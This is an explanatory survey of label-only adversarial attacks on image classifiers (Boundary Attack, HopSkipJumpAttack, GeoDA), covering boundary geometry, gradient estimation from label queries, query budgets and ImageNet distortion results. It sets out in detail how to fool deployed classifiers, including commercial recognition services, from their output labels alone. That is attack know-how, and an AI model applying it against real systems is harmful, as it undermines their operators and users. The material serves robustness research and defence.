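# Label-only attacks on image classifiers: distortion, query budget and success rate for HSJA, GeoDA, QEBA and SurFree

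## What a label-only attack can see, and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person sees little or no difference. For images, the attacker makes small changes to pixel values. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of the object-recognition network VGG-19, which might correctly identify a tiger cat in a photograph but label the same photograph a bus after a slight but specific change to the pixels.

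Researchers usually test such attacks at realistic image sizes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained on it typically take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers per image. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the attacker looks for a nearby point with a different label. The difficulty of this search depends mostly on how much of the model the attacker can observe.

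### Three levels of access

An attacker with full access (the "white-box" setting) has the network's weights and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the image's 150,528 values to make the correct class less likely. An attacker with access to scores can only submit images and read the class probabilities, but can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image. If a change lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.93 to 0.92, it moves the image in a useful direction.

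A label-only attacker submits an image and receives only the name of the most probable class, the top-1 label. The literature also calls this setting decision-based or hard-label. A small change to an ordinary photograph almost always leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to the fact that labels flip only near the border between two classes, which makes the function the attacker has to minimise discontinuous.

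An attacker can get round this problem with a surrogate model, another network whose internals the attacker can inspect. The attacker builds an adversarial example against the surrogate and hopes that it also fools the target. This takes few queries or none (a query is one image submitted and one label returned), but it requires a suitable surrogate and sometimes part of the training data, and according to Ma and colleagues it succeeds inconsistently. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), GeoDA, QEBA and SurFree, the central attacks in the work from 2019 to 2021, use only queries and no surrogate.

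### The boundary and its normal vector

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and c(·) for the label that the classifier returns. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and its task is to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The distortion ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all 150,528 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A targeted attack replaces the condition with c(x′) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose beforehand. The images labelled t are only some of the wrongly labelled images, so the smallest possible targeted distortion can never be less than the smallest possible untargeted one, and it is usually much larger.

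Finding a wrongly labelled image is easy. Random noise is normally enough for an untargeted attack, and a photograph of class t is enough for a targeted one. The hard part is moving that image closer to x while keeping the label wrong. The older procedure works in the opposite direction, starting at x and moving outwards until the label changes.

The decision boundary is the surface in image space where the label changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes it using a margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The margin is positive where the attack has succeeded, negative where it has not, and zero on the boundary. A label-only attacker learns just the sign of the margin at each submitted image, or one bit per query.

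To reach the boundary, the attacker runs a binary search along the straight line from x to a misclassified image y, querying the midpoint at each step. A misclassified midpoint replaces y as the far end of the interval, and a correctly classified one replaces x as the near end. Each query halves the interval in which the label must change, so ten queries on a line of length 60 locate a crossing to within about 0.06. The attacker uses the misclassified end of the final interval as the boundary point. This may not be the crossing nearest to x, because the line can pass through several class regions.

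Small perturbations become informative at a boundary point. If the surface there looks flat at the scale of the perturbation, about half of all random perturbations keep the wrong label and half restore the correct one. Which label a perturbation produces depends on the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to the surface. This vector lies along the gradient of the margin, because the gradient at any boundary point is orthogonal to the boundary (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*).

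Estimating the normal vector is worth many queries. Suppose the boundary were flat. Let b be a point on it, n its unit normal vector, and ψ the angle between n and the line from x to b. The closest misclassified point to x would then lie along n, at distance ‖b − x‖ cos ψ. With ‖b − x‖ = 40 and ψ = 60°, knowing n would let the attack cut the distortion from 40 to 20 in a single move.

In practice ψ starts much closer to 90°. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that for sufficiently flat boundaries, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about √D times the shortest distance, where D is the number of dimensions. For ImageNet √D is roughly 388, so a boundary 0.1 away in the best direction is about 39 away in a typical random one. If the search is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(D/m). The best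 perturbation in a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions is therefore about ten times the true minimum.

### How flat the boundary really is

Most of this reasoning assumes a flat boundary, and there is good evidence that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions, though not all. Fawzi and colleagues measured its curvature near 1,000 validation images for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. At the boundary point closest to each image, the curvature was approximately zero in the large majority of directions and substantial in a few. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern in distances, with the boundary close in a few directions and farther away in most.

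The few curved directions, however, are the ones that matter to an attacker. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most strongly curved directions that different images had in common and measured how much of a perturbation's length fell within them. The share was 0.25 for random noise, but for adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, reached a compatible result with a new method of measurement, finding that curvature was notably larger within subspaces built from adversarial directions than within random ones. They also found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined, so the surface is shaped something like a saddle. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the surface flatter.

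Two-dimensional slices of the decision boundary in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) range from flat to highly curved around the same kind of data point, depending on which directions span the slice. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*, concluded that a flat model of the boundary can't fully account for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on a large share of all images.

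Estimating the normal vector only requires the boundary to look flat within the tiny radius of the test perturbations, but jumping to the predicted nearest point requires it to look flat across the whole remaining distortion. No attack finishes in one jump because this second requirement is much stronger. The curvature measurements come from small images (CIFAR-10 and, in the work of Paiton and colleagues, the handwritten digits of MNIST), so extending them to ImageNet is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

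One jump is not enough, so the attacks that estimate a gradient repeat a loop, which *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer) divides into three steps. The attacker finds a boundary point by binary search, estimates the normal vector there by submitting many slightly perturbed copies of that point, and moves the image along the estimate before returning to the boundary. Nearly all the queries go into the estimate, and the best image found so far does not change during that step, so a graph of distortion against queries shows a plateau, then a sudden drop when the image moves. More queries per estimate give a better direction but a longer plateau. HSJA, GeoDA and QEBA balance the two differently, and SurFree avoids the trade-off by not estimating the normal vector.

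### Counting success

An attack that works by gradual improvement has no natural finishing line, so its result is a curve. Maho and colleagues define d(k, x) as the smallest distortion among those of the first k queries that the classifier got wrong:

d(k, x) = min ‖q_j − x‖₂ over all j ≤ k with c(q_j) ≠ c(x),

where q_j is the j-th image submitted. This number can only fall or stay level as k grows. Its mean over N test images, d(k), shows how quickly an attack makes progress on average. The success rate fixes a target distortion d_t and a query budget K and counts the images that meet both:

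S(d_t, K) = (number of images with d(K, x) ≤ d_t) / N.

A success rate needs both a distortion threshold and a query budget. A label-only attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, so without a limit on distortion it succeeds as soon as it finds a starting point. A claim of 100% success with no distortion threshold is therefore meaningless, since an attack on a picture of a cat could meet it with any screen of noise that the classifier doesn't label as a cat. Chen and colleagues likewise count an adversarial example as a success only when its distortion stays within a stated limit. They also note that accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times (1 − success rate), so a network that is right on 70% of images falls to 35% when the attack succeeds on half of those it had classified correctly.

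The mean distortion and the success rate can give quite different impressions of the same run. Suppose an attack reaches distortions of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 49 on five images. The mean is 14, higher than four of the five distortions, because the fifth is so large. The median is 6. The success rate is 0.4 at d_t = 5 and 0.8 at both d_t = 10 and d_t = 30. Chen and colleagues report medians and Maho and colleagues report means, so their figures are not directly comparable. A median, however, can be read off the success curve as the target distortion at which half the images count as successes.

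Papers also report distortion in different units. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the root-mean-square change per value, in grey levels out of 255, is 255 × ℓ2 / √150,528, or about 0.657 times the ℓ2 distortion. Some papers report the mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 distortion divided by 150,528.

| ℓ2 distortion | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square change (grey levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|
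| 3.9 | 0.0001 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.00066 | 6.6 |
| 12.3 | 0.001 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 0.0060 | 19.7 |
| 38.8 | 0.01 | 25.5 |

Chen and colleagues use the same conversion to grey levels, but they round up and call the unit "bits". Differences look larger in mean squared error than in ℓ2, because a hundredfold drop in mean squared error is only a tenfold drop in ℓ2 distortion. The conversion also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many, so the same ℓ2 distortion means a change seven times as large per value on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 distortion of 5, for example, is 3.3 grey levels on ImageNet and 23 on CIFAR-10. These figures are averages over the whole picture, so an attack that concentrates its changes in one area can have a modest ℓ2 distortion and still be plainly visible there.

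### From watermark detectors to the Boundary Attack

The label-only problem is older than deep learning. A digital watermark is an invisible mark in an image, and a watermark detector is a classifier that reports whether the mark is present or absent. Someone who wants to remove the mark but can see only the detector's answers must find the smallest change that flips the answer. Maho and colleagues trace attacks of this kind back to 1997 and find that they already used binary search to locate the boundary, gradient estimates at boundary points and a search restricted to fewer dimensions, as modern attacks do. They judge HSJA very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which Comesaña and colleagues published in 2006. A 2007 watermarking attack replaced the gradient estimate with random directions, and SurFree is partly based on it.

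Label-only attacks on deep networks for natural images started with the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues released in December 2017 and presented at a conference in 2018. The attack is a random walk that begins with noise the classifier labels differently from the original image. At each step, the attacker draws a random perturbation and adjusts it so that the image moves sideways, at constant distance from the original. If the label still differs from the original's, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and tests again. The attacker discards moves that restore the original label. Where the boundary looks flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the label different, so the attacker shortens them if the share is much lower and can lengthen them if it is higher. The walk has converged when the steps towards the original shrink to zero.

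The Boundary Attack's results were surprisingly close to those of attacks with full access to the network. On 250 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, it reached a median mean squared error of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini & Wagner attack, both of which use the true gradient. If those figures refer to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the ℓ2 distortion was about 0.12, which averages less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, measured on a sample of 20 images. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network, and Carlini & Wagner needed 16,000 of each.

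Defences that only hide the gradient did not stop the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that leaves the gradient close to zero. A simple gradient attack failed, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Its median error rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and roughly doubled, from a very low level, on CIFAR-10. It also fooled two commercial recognition models from Clarifai, although most of those perturbations had errors between 0.001 and 0.01, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

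Chen and colleagues later ran the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet images with far smaller budgets. The median ℓ2 distortion was 36.9 after 1,000 queries, 32.0 after 5,000 and 2.7 after 20,000, so the images were still heavily distorted after several thousand queries. They attribute part of this inefficiency to the attack discarding rejected perturbations, even though each one reveals which side of the boundary it landed on.

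Query counts then fell quickly. Maho and colleagues put the Boundary Attack at around a million queries per image, HSJA and QEBA at tens of thousands and GeoDA at some thousands, and they found no earlier label-only paper that reported ImageNet results with fewer than one thousand. Part of this drop comes from accepting more distortion. The Boundary Attack took the 1.2 million queries to converge, at a distortion far below anything visible, but it had already brought the median distortion below two grey levels by its 20,000th query.

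## HopSkipJumpAttack: estimating a gradient from label changes

HSJA (Chen et al.) combines the labels of a hundred or more small perturbations into each estimate of the boundary's normal vector. It uses perturbations that land on either side of the boundary, including those that the Boundary Attack discards.

### One iteration

Each iteration begins with a misclassified image. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues make the first one by blending the original image x with random noise, increasing the proportion of noise until the label changes. A binary search from the misclassified image towards x gives the boundary point b.

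The attacker then draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and submits the B images b + δuᵢ, where δ is a small number. Let φᵢ be +1 if the i-th image is misclassified and −1 if it gets its original label back. The basic gradient estimate is the average

(1/B) Σ φᵢuᵢ.

HopSkipJumpAttack averages the sampled directions after reversing those that restore the correct label. Nearly every direction then has a small component along the normal vector, pointing into the misclassified region, and these components add up. The components parallel to the boundary are random and largely cancel.

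The cancellation is worse when the labels are unevenly split, which happens because b never lies exactly on the boundary. HSJA therefore subtracts the mean label φ̄ from each label before averaging:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)uᵢ.

Suppose 84 of 100 perturbations keep the wrong label and 16 restore the correct one. The mean label is 0.68, and subtracting it changes the weights from +1 and −1 to +0.32 and −1.68. This gives the rarer label more weight and lowers the average squared weight, which determines the noise in the estimate, from 1 to 0.54. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean reduces the variance once the mean label is of order 1/√B or more, where B is the number of perturbations. For 100 perturbations, that threshold corresponds to a split of roughly 55 to 45.

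The attacker then scales the gradient estimate to length 1, multiplies it by a step size ξ and adds the result to b. In iteration t, ξ starts at ‖b − x‖/√t. If the resulting image has the original label, the attacker halves ξ and tries again until the image is misclassified. The next iteration starts with a binary search from this image towards x.

The move usually takes the image farther from x, and only the search that follows reduces the distortion. In the earlier example, the boundary is flat, b is 40 from x, and the line from x to b is at 60° to the normal, so the closest misclassified point is 20 away. In the first iteration ξ is 40, and a step of that length along the exact normal puts the image about 69 from x. The line from there back to x crosses the boundary at a distance of 23, so one iteration cuts the distortion from 40 to close to the minimum of 20.

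A real estimate is far less accurate. On a flat boundary at ImageNet size, an estimate from 100 perturbations has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true normal, an angle of nearly 89°. The step can still greatly reduce the distortion. In the earlier example, the boundary is 0.1 from x along the normal, and b is 39 from x. A step of length 39 with a cosine of 0.02 moves the image 0.8 along the normal, from 0.1 to 0.9, and about 39 sideways. The image is now about 55 from x, but the line between them crosses the boundary a ninth of the way from x, which gives a distortion of about 6.

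Continuing this calculation gives a distortion of about 1.8 after five updates. Chen and colleagues measured a median distortion of 9.75 on ImageNet at roughly that stage, so real boundaries are much harder for the attack than a flat one.

### How small the perturbations are

The perturbation size δ and the precision of the binary search must be chosen together. In D dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of about 1/√D along the normal to the boundary, so a perturbation of size δ typically moves the image only about δ/√D towards or away from the boundary. If b lies much farther than δ/√D inside the misclassified region, almost every perturbed image still gets the wrong label and the estimate is nearly useless.

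Chen and colleagues therefore continue the binary search until the remaining interval is at most a fraction θ = D^(−3/2) of the line being searched, and set δ to 1/D of that line's length. With these values, the gap between b and the boundary is at most δ/√D. A gap of that size would produce the 84-to-16 split in the example above, but a typical gap is smaller. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts HSJA to classifiers with random outputs, gives the same relation between θ and δ in its account of HSJA.

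On a line of length 39, the perturbation size δ is about 0.00026 for the whole image, which is thousands of times less than one grey level per pixel value. If the attacker had to round each image to whole grey levels before submitting it, this would erase the perturbations.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of perturbation size δ by attacking a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and measuring the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. They varied δ from a hundredth of the recommended size to a hundred times it. The recommended size gave the highest cosine on average, and subtracting the mean label helped most when δ was badly chosen. The recommended size in this test was ten times the one in the paper's main formula, so the exact constant seems to depend on tuning.

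### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem about the estimate concerns its bias. Let S be the margin, ∇S its gradient at the boundary point, and L a limit on how quickly this gradient changes from place to place. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²D² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The proof separates the perturbations by their component along the gradient. If that component is large enough, the label is the same as it would be for a flat boundary. Curvature can change the label only for perturbations almost parallel to the boundary, and the proof bounds the share of such perturbations. Most random directions in high dimensions are almost parallel to the boundary, so D appears in the bound and δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/D. When δ is 1/D of the distortion, the product δD equals the distortion, and the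 bound no longer depends on the size of the image.

This guarantee applies to the expected estimate, the average over infinitely many perturbations. It rules out a systematic error as δ goes to zero, but an estimate from a single batch of 100 still has a lot of random error, as the cosine of 0.02 shows.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the repeated steps converge, under the assumption that the attacker knows the true gradient. They measure progress by r, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from x to the boundary point. When r = 1, this line meets the boundary at a right angle and the attack has reached a stationary point, where small moves along the boundary bring no first-order improvement. With a step size of ‖b − x‖·t^(−q), for some q between ½ and 1, the theorem states that

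1 − r ≤ c·t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The attack itself uses q = ½, which lies just outside the range that the theorem covers. Its step size is therefore a choice that the theory suggests, and the support for it is experimental. On CIFAR-10, steps of ‖b − x‖/√t did better than steps that shrank as 1/t, steps that stayed in fixed proportion to the distance, and steps of constant length. Searching over a grid of step sizes eventually converged about as fast but used more queries at the start.

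Even with a perfect gradient, a stationary point may not be the nearest adversarial image. Suppose x lies between two stretches of the decision boundary, one at distance 3 on the left and the other at distance 5 on the right. The closest point on each stretch meets the right-angle condition. An attack that starts beyond the right stretch can settle at the point at distance 5 and never find the one at distance 3. The bias theorem doesn't prevent this, because an accurate normal vector on the right stretch contains no information about the left one.

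The convergence proof also assumes two classes and a margin that is twice differentiable, but the attack can work without that smoothness. Chen and colleagues ran it on a random forest, a model built from decision trees, which classified MNIST digits after preprocessing had turned every pixel black or white. With the cut-off at 0.5, HSJA reached a median ℓ2 distortion of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

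### Counting the queries

The tolerance determines how many queries the binary search takes. For ImageNet, D^(3/2) is about 58 million, and halving an interval 26 times shrinks it by a factor of 67 million, so each search takes 26 queries. The gradient batch in iteration t uses 100√t queries, which makes later estimates less noisy. Testing the step takes at least one more query. If the first step size always works, the query counts are as follows.

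| Iteration | Binary search | Gradient batch | Step test | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 1 | 127 |
| 2 | 26 | 141 | 1 | 295 |
| 3 | 26 | 173 | 1 | 495 |
| 4 | 26 | 200 | 1 | 722 |
| 5 | 26 | 223 | 1 | 972 |
| 6 | 26 | 244 | 1 | 1,243 |

HSJA can therefore make three updates with 500 queries, five with 1,000, about 16 with 5,000 and about 42 with 20,000. Because the batches keep growing, raising the budget from 1,000 to 20,000 queries gives only about eight times as many updates.

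These totals leave out the search for a starting image, which can matter at small budgets. In version 2 of Foolbox, a library of attacks, the default noise-blending procedure tries up to 1,000 steps, according to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*. The same documentation gives 64 iterations as the default for HSJA, which works out at about 36,000 queries per ImageNet image. Chen and colleagues caution in their code's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that the parameter "maxnumevals" limits the queries for each gradient estimate, not the whole attack, so anyone comparing HSJA with other attacks has to count the total separately.

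The table also shows why HSJA's distortion curve has plateaus. After the first update, the binary search uses queries 128 to 153, and the distortion can fall quickly as the image moves back towards x. HSJA then uses queries 154 to 294 for the second gradient estimate. About half of the queried images may be misclassified, but they all lie within δ of the boundary point, so they barely change the best distortion. Query 295 tests a step that normally leads away from x. The curve is therefore flat for 142 queries and can drop again only when the next binary search begins at query 296. The third plateau lasts 174 queries and the fourth 201. In total, HSJA uses 837 of the first 972 queries for gradient batches.

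The result can depend on where the query budget ends relative to these drops. A limit of 500 queries stops the attack five queries into the binary search that follows its third update. Five halvings locate the crossing to within 1/32 of the line, so the attack has probably already achieved most of the gain from that update. With a limit of 490, the attacker would have used nearly all the queries needed for the third estimate and gained nothing from them.

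### Smaller batches

Starting with a smaller batch can shorten the plateaus. According to the Foolbox documentation, a larger initial batch saves computing time but may make the attack less query-efficient. With an initial batch of 10 instead of 100, the gradient estimates in the first four iterations use 10, 14, 17 and 20 queries. The binary search takes 26 queries per iteration, more than the gradient estimate through the sixth iteration. The attack now makes ten updates within 500 queries, but the searches use 260 of those queries and the estimates only 222.

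This calculation depends on the tolerance, which differs between implementations. Foolbox 2 uses γ/D^1.5 with a default γ of 1, which matches the paper, so the search takes 26 queries. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* sets the tolerance to 0.01/√D, and at ImageNet size the search would then need only 16 queries. With that tolerance and an initial batch of 10, the estimates would use more queries than the search from the third iteration onwards, and 500 queries would allow twelve updates. With the standard batch of 100, the looser tolerance makes little difference, since 500 queries still allow three updates and 1,000 allow five.

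A looser search also requires larger perturbations. The Holistic AI code sets δ to a tenth of the pixel range in the first iteration and to 1% of the current distortion after that. The later value is about 1,500 times the one given by the paper's formula, so the boundary has to be roughly flat over a wider area. According to the comments in the code, this rule comes from Chen and colleagues' program, which differs from their paper on this point.

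Maho and colleagues observed that the number of queries HSJA uses for its gradient estimates does not affect how fast it converges, because less accurate estimates bring smaller improvements but more of them. The query counts fit this observation. Cutting the initial batch from 100 to 10 multiplies the number of updates within 1,000 queries by 3.4, from 5 to 17. An estimate's accuracy, measured by its cosine with the true normal, grows with the square root of the batch size, so it falls by a factor of about 3.2. If the improvement per update is roughly proportional to that accuracy, the two effects nearly cancel. The smaller batch would converge faster if the binary search did not use a fixed number of queries per update.

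### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested HSJA on a pre-trained ResNet-50 with 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, spread evenly over ten randomly chosen classes. They allowed at most 25,000 queries per image. They compared HSJA with the Boundary Attack and Opt Attack. Opt Attack, by Cheng and colleagues, turns the label-only problem into a continuous one and solves it with randomised gradient updates. The table gives the median ℓ2 distortion.

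| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| Untargeted | HSJA | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | Opt Attack | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Targeted | HSJA | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HSJA had the lowest median distortion in every column, and its lead was largest at moderate budgets. After 5,000 queries, its median was lower than the Boundary Attack's after 20,000, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Opt Attack had a lower median than the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but a higher one at 20,000.

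The untargeted medians for HSJA correspond to average changes of about 6.4, 1.5 and 0.6 grey levels per value. At 1,000 queries, half the images therefore needed an average change of more than 6 grey levels. The medians come from only 100 images in ten classes, so they are fairly rough estimates for ImageNet as a whole.

HSJA had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on image size and the smoothness of the boundary. Their results on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, are consistent with this. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the median distortion of the untargeted attack fell from 0.21 to 0.13 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, while on ImageNet it fell from 2.30 to 0.84 and was still dropping.

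Chen and colleagues cite an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.96 on ImageNet for the targeted Carlini & Wagner attack, which has full access to the network. Untargeted HSJA reached a similar level with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, though untargeted attacks are easier. Targeted HSJA did not reach that level within 25,000 queries.

HSJA has a version for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. This version uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, its median ℓ∞ distortion was 0.057 (about 15 grey levels) after 1,000 queries and 0.007 (about 2 grey levels) after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians were 0.262 and 0.030 at the same query counts.

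### Why targeted attacks cost so much more

After 20,000 queries, targeted HSJA's median distortion was 10.95, still slightly worse than the untargeted attack's after 1,000. This is partly because a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, a restriction that matters more when there are many classes. After 5,000 queries on ResNets, the targeted median was about twice the untargeted one on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), more than 11 times as large on CIFAR-100 (100 classes, same image size), and 17 times as large on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

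The greater distance to the target class also makes each noisy gradient estimate less useful. In the flat-boundary example, one step cut the distortion from 39 to 6 because the movement of 0.8 along the normal was large compared with the distance of 0.1 between x and the boundary. If the shortest distance for a targeted attack is taken to be Carlini & Wagner's 0.96 and the distortion is still 72, the same calculation gives a movement of about 1.5 along the normal, and the distortion falls only to about 40.

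The measured results were worse, with the targeted median still at 72 after 1,000 queries and about five updates, so a flat boundary is a poor description of the region around a target class. Chen and colleagues give the starting image as another cause. A randomly chosen photograph of the target class can lead the attack to a part of the boundary where it gets trapped in a poor local minimum, and they suggest choosing the starting image more systematically as future work.

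## GeoDA: treating the boundary as flat and planning the queries

HSJA uses its estimated normal vector to step away from the boundary, and the distortion only falls in the binary search afterwards. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of estimate, but treats the boundary near the original image x as flat and searches along its normal starting from x. It also calculates beforehand how many queries each estimate should get. GeoDA builds on qFool, which Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019). qFool has nearly the same geometry but sets the size of each batch of queries by trial as it runs.

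### One iteration

Let b be a boundary point and w the unit normal vector there. GeoDA replaces the boundary with the hyperplane through b perpendicular to w and looks for the shortest perturbation v that reaches it:

minimise ‖v‖₂ subject to w·(x + v − b) = 0.

The solution lies along w and has length |w·(b − x)|. The attacker already has b from a binary search and only needs to find w. An iteration runs as follows.

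1. Draw N random perturbations η₁, …, η_N from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and submit the images b + ηᵢ.
2. Reverse the sign of every perturbation that restores the correct label.
3. Average the N perturbations and scale the result to length 1. This is the estimate ŵ.
4. Go back to x and search along ŵ for the shortest distance r̂ at which x + r̂ŵ is misclassified. That image is the next boundary point.

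After the sign reversals, all the perturbations point to the misclassified side of the hyperplane. The mean of this half-Gaussian points along w and has length √(2/π)σ, or about 0.8σ.

HSJA's basic estimate is nearly the same average, since Gaussian perturbations in 150,528 dimensions all have nearly the same length. To handle unevenly split labels, HSJA subtracts the mean label, while GeoDA relies on a value of σ that splits the labels about evenly. *GeoDA* reports a test of 1,000 queries around one boundary point for a range of σ. When σ was too small, no perturbation restored the correct label, because the point was slightly inside the misclassified region. When σ was too large, the noise itself caused misclassification. qFool adjusts the size of its perturbations after each batch, according to how far the labels were from an even split.

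### Restarting from the original image

In the earlier example, where the distortion is 40 and the normal is exact, GeoDA reaches the nearest boundary point in one search, at distance 20. HSJA's first iteration ends at distance 23.

The difference matters more when the estimate is poor. On a flat boundary at distance r, a search along a direction whose cosine with the true normal is c meets the boundary at distance r/c. With r = 0.1 and c = 0.02, the distortion is 5, close to the 6 that HSJA reached under the same conditions. But r/c doesn't depend on b, so the accuracy of the latest estimate determines GeoDA's distortion. A second batch of the same size would leave it at about 5, while HSJA would keep improving because each step builds on the previous ones. To keep improving, GeoDA needs increasingly large batches or has to reuse earlier estimates, which *GeoDA* mentions as an option.

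The restart also means that GeoDA, unlike HSJA, is not guaranteed to find a boundary crossing. HSJA's binary search runs between a misclassified image and a correctly classified one, so there is always a crossing between them, whereas GeoDA must first find a misclassified image on its new line. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) point out in *CGBA* that a search along the estimated normal may miss the misclassified region entirely where the boundary is strongly curved and the region is narrow. Even on a flat boundary, an error in the normal makes the distortion larger than necessary.

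For this reason, GeoDA is an untargeted attack. Liu and colleagues had already found the flat model unsuitable for targeted attacks, because an image of the target class can be very far from x. Their targeted version of qFool takes a small step off the boundary and then searches back towards x, much as HSJA does.

### How good an estimate is

Rahmati and colleagues bound the error of the average before scaling. If μ is the true mean, μ̄ the average of N perturbations, C their covariance matrix and ν its largest eigenvalue, then with probability at least 1 − p

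‖μ̄ − μ‖ ≤ √(tr C / N) + √(2ν log(1/p) / N).

Both terms fall as 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. The trace of C, the sum of the variances in all directions, is about D when σ = 1. For ImageNet and N = 70, the first term is √(150,528/70), or about 46, while μ has length 0.8. Reducing the noise to the length of μ would take about 236,000 perturbations.

Such an estimate is still useful. Its cosine with the true normal is about 0.017, compared with a typical 0.003 for a random direction, so on a flat boundary the search ends at about 58 times the minimum distance instead of 388 times. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), whose attack keeps GeoDA's estimator, warns that the estimate may not be perpendicular to the boundary, because there are far fewer queries than dimensions.

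### Convergence on a curved boundary

On a curved boundary, GeoDA needs several iterations even with exact normals, because the normal at b differs from the normal at the nearest point. Rahmati and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary. They prove that if κr < 1, and the attacker has unlimited queries for each estimate, the distortion r̂_t converges to the minimum r, with

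(r̂_{t+1} − r) / (r̂_t − r) → λ, for some λ < 1.

The condition κr < 1 means that the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than the shortest distance from x to the boundary. After enough iterations, each further iteration removes a fixed share, 1 − λ, of the remaining excess distortion.

For a spherical boundary, each iteration near the end multiplies the angle between the search direction and the best direction by r/R. The excess distortion is proportional to the square of this angle, so it shrinks by a factor of λ = (r/R)² = (κr)² per iteration. The supplement to the paper gives a smaller value, r²(R − r) / (R²(R + r)), apparently by mistake, because one equation in the proof puts the centre of the sphere at R − r from x and another puts it at R + r. Both values are below 1, as the paper concludes.

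The proof also requires the squared tangent of the angle between the starting direction and the best one to be at most 0.2R/r, which allows about 32° when R = 2r. A random starting direction on ImageNet is nearly 90° off, so the theorem applies to the last part of an attack, when the direction is already close to the best one. The theorem also covers only a single curved stretch of boundary. When there are two, GeoDA can still converge to the farther one, as HSJA can.

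### Separating curvature from query noise

With a limited budget, each estimate adds its own error. Let r₀ be the distance from x to the first boundary point, T the number of iterations and Nᵢ the number of queries in batch i. The second theorem in *GeoDA* bounds the final excess distortion by

λ^T(r₀ − r) − e ≤ r̂_T − r ≤ λ^T(r₀ − r) + e, where e = γ Σ λ^(T−i) rᵢ / √Nᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the distortion that the exact normal would give in iteration i, and γ is roughly √D and comes from the bound on the estimate. The first term, λ^T(r₀ − r), is due to curvature and can be reduced only by more iterations, while the second, e, is due to noisy estimates and can be reduced only by more queries. A fixed query budget forces a trade-off between the two, since more iterations leave fewer queries for each.

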